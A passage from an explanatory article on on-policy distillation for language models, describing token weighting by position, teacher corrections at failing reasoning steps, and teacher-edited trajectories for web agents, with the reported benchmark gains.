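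In another test, Liao and colleagues took the histories from models larger or stronger than the teacher. The student did worse, although these histories presumably contained fewer mistakes. The researchers conclude that the histories should resemble what the teacher would produce, because the teacher's predictions are most reliable on those.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* keeps the student's texts and changes how much each token counts. The weight of a token is

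1 + 0.5 × (1 − share of the total disagreement so far),

where disagreement is the sum of the absolute values of the scores A. The first token has a weight of 1.5, and the weight falls towards 1 as disagreements accumulate. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised the final average over five mathematics and programming tests from 55.3 to 57.1 per cent. The benefit was larger early in training. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the new weights added 6.9 points after ten updates but only 1.7 by the end.

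Wang and colleagues instead intervene when the student goes wrong. For each reasoning step, they calculate the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, give a mean of 0.42. The step passes if the mean is above a threshold, which is lower when the teacher is uncertain and several continuations could be good. If a step fails, they look back for the sharpest drop, since the cause may lie a few steps earlier, and the teacher writes a new continuation from just before it.

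The training text then contains the student's reasoning up to the failure, a sentence that marks the change, and the teacher's correction, so the student learns how to recover as well as what a correct solution looks like. Training on this text raised reasoning scores by about 3 per cent on average for three students. In the forum discussion of LeCun's argument, one commenter had proposed a similar collection of model mistakes and corrections, but thought it would have to be many times larger than the internet. That estimate assumed that people would write corrections for every kind of mistake, whereas here the teacher model writes them only for mistakes that a particular student makes.

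The probability-based methods do not work if the teacher is a commercial model that returns text without token probabilities. For web agents, Ishmam and Marino therefore use the teacher to edit the student's responses. The student first learns to imitate recordings of the teacher's successful runs, then attempts the training tasks itself. For every failed attempt, the teacher finds the first mistake and rewrites the student's responses from that step on, including the reasoning, plan and notes. Correcting only the mouse click would leave the faulty plan in the text, where it would influence later steps.

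The teacher's edits created a new problem because their style differed from the student's. The log loss was largest on unfamiliar wording, and the tokens of the corrected action made up only a few per cent of the total. Ishmam and Marino therefore had the teacher imitate the student's style, and they gave more weight to reasoning that made the corrected action more likely. On TimeWarp, a set of web tasks on sites with designs from different periods, their students scored about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than students trained by cloning, by reinforcement learning or with other kinds of teacher edits. The improvement carried over to site designs outside the training data and to live websites.
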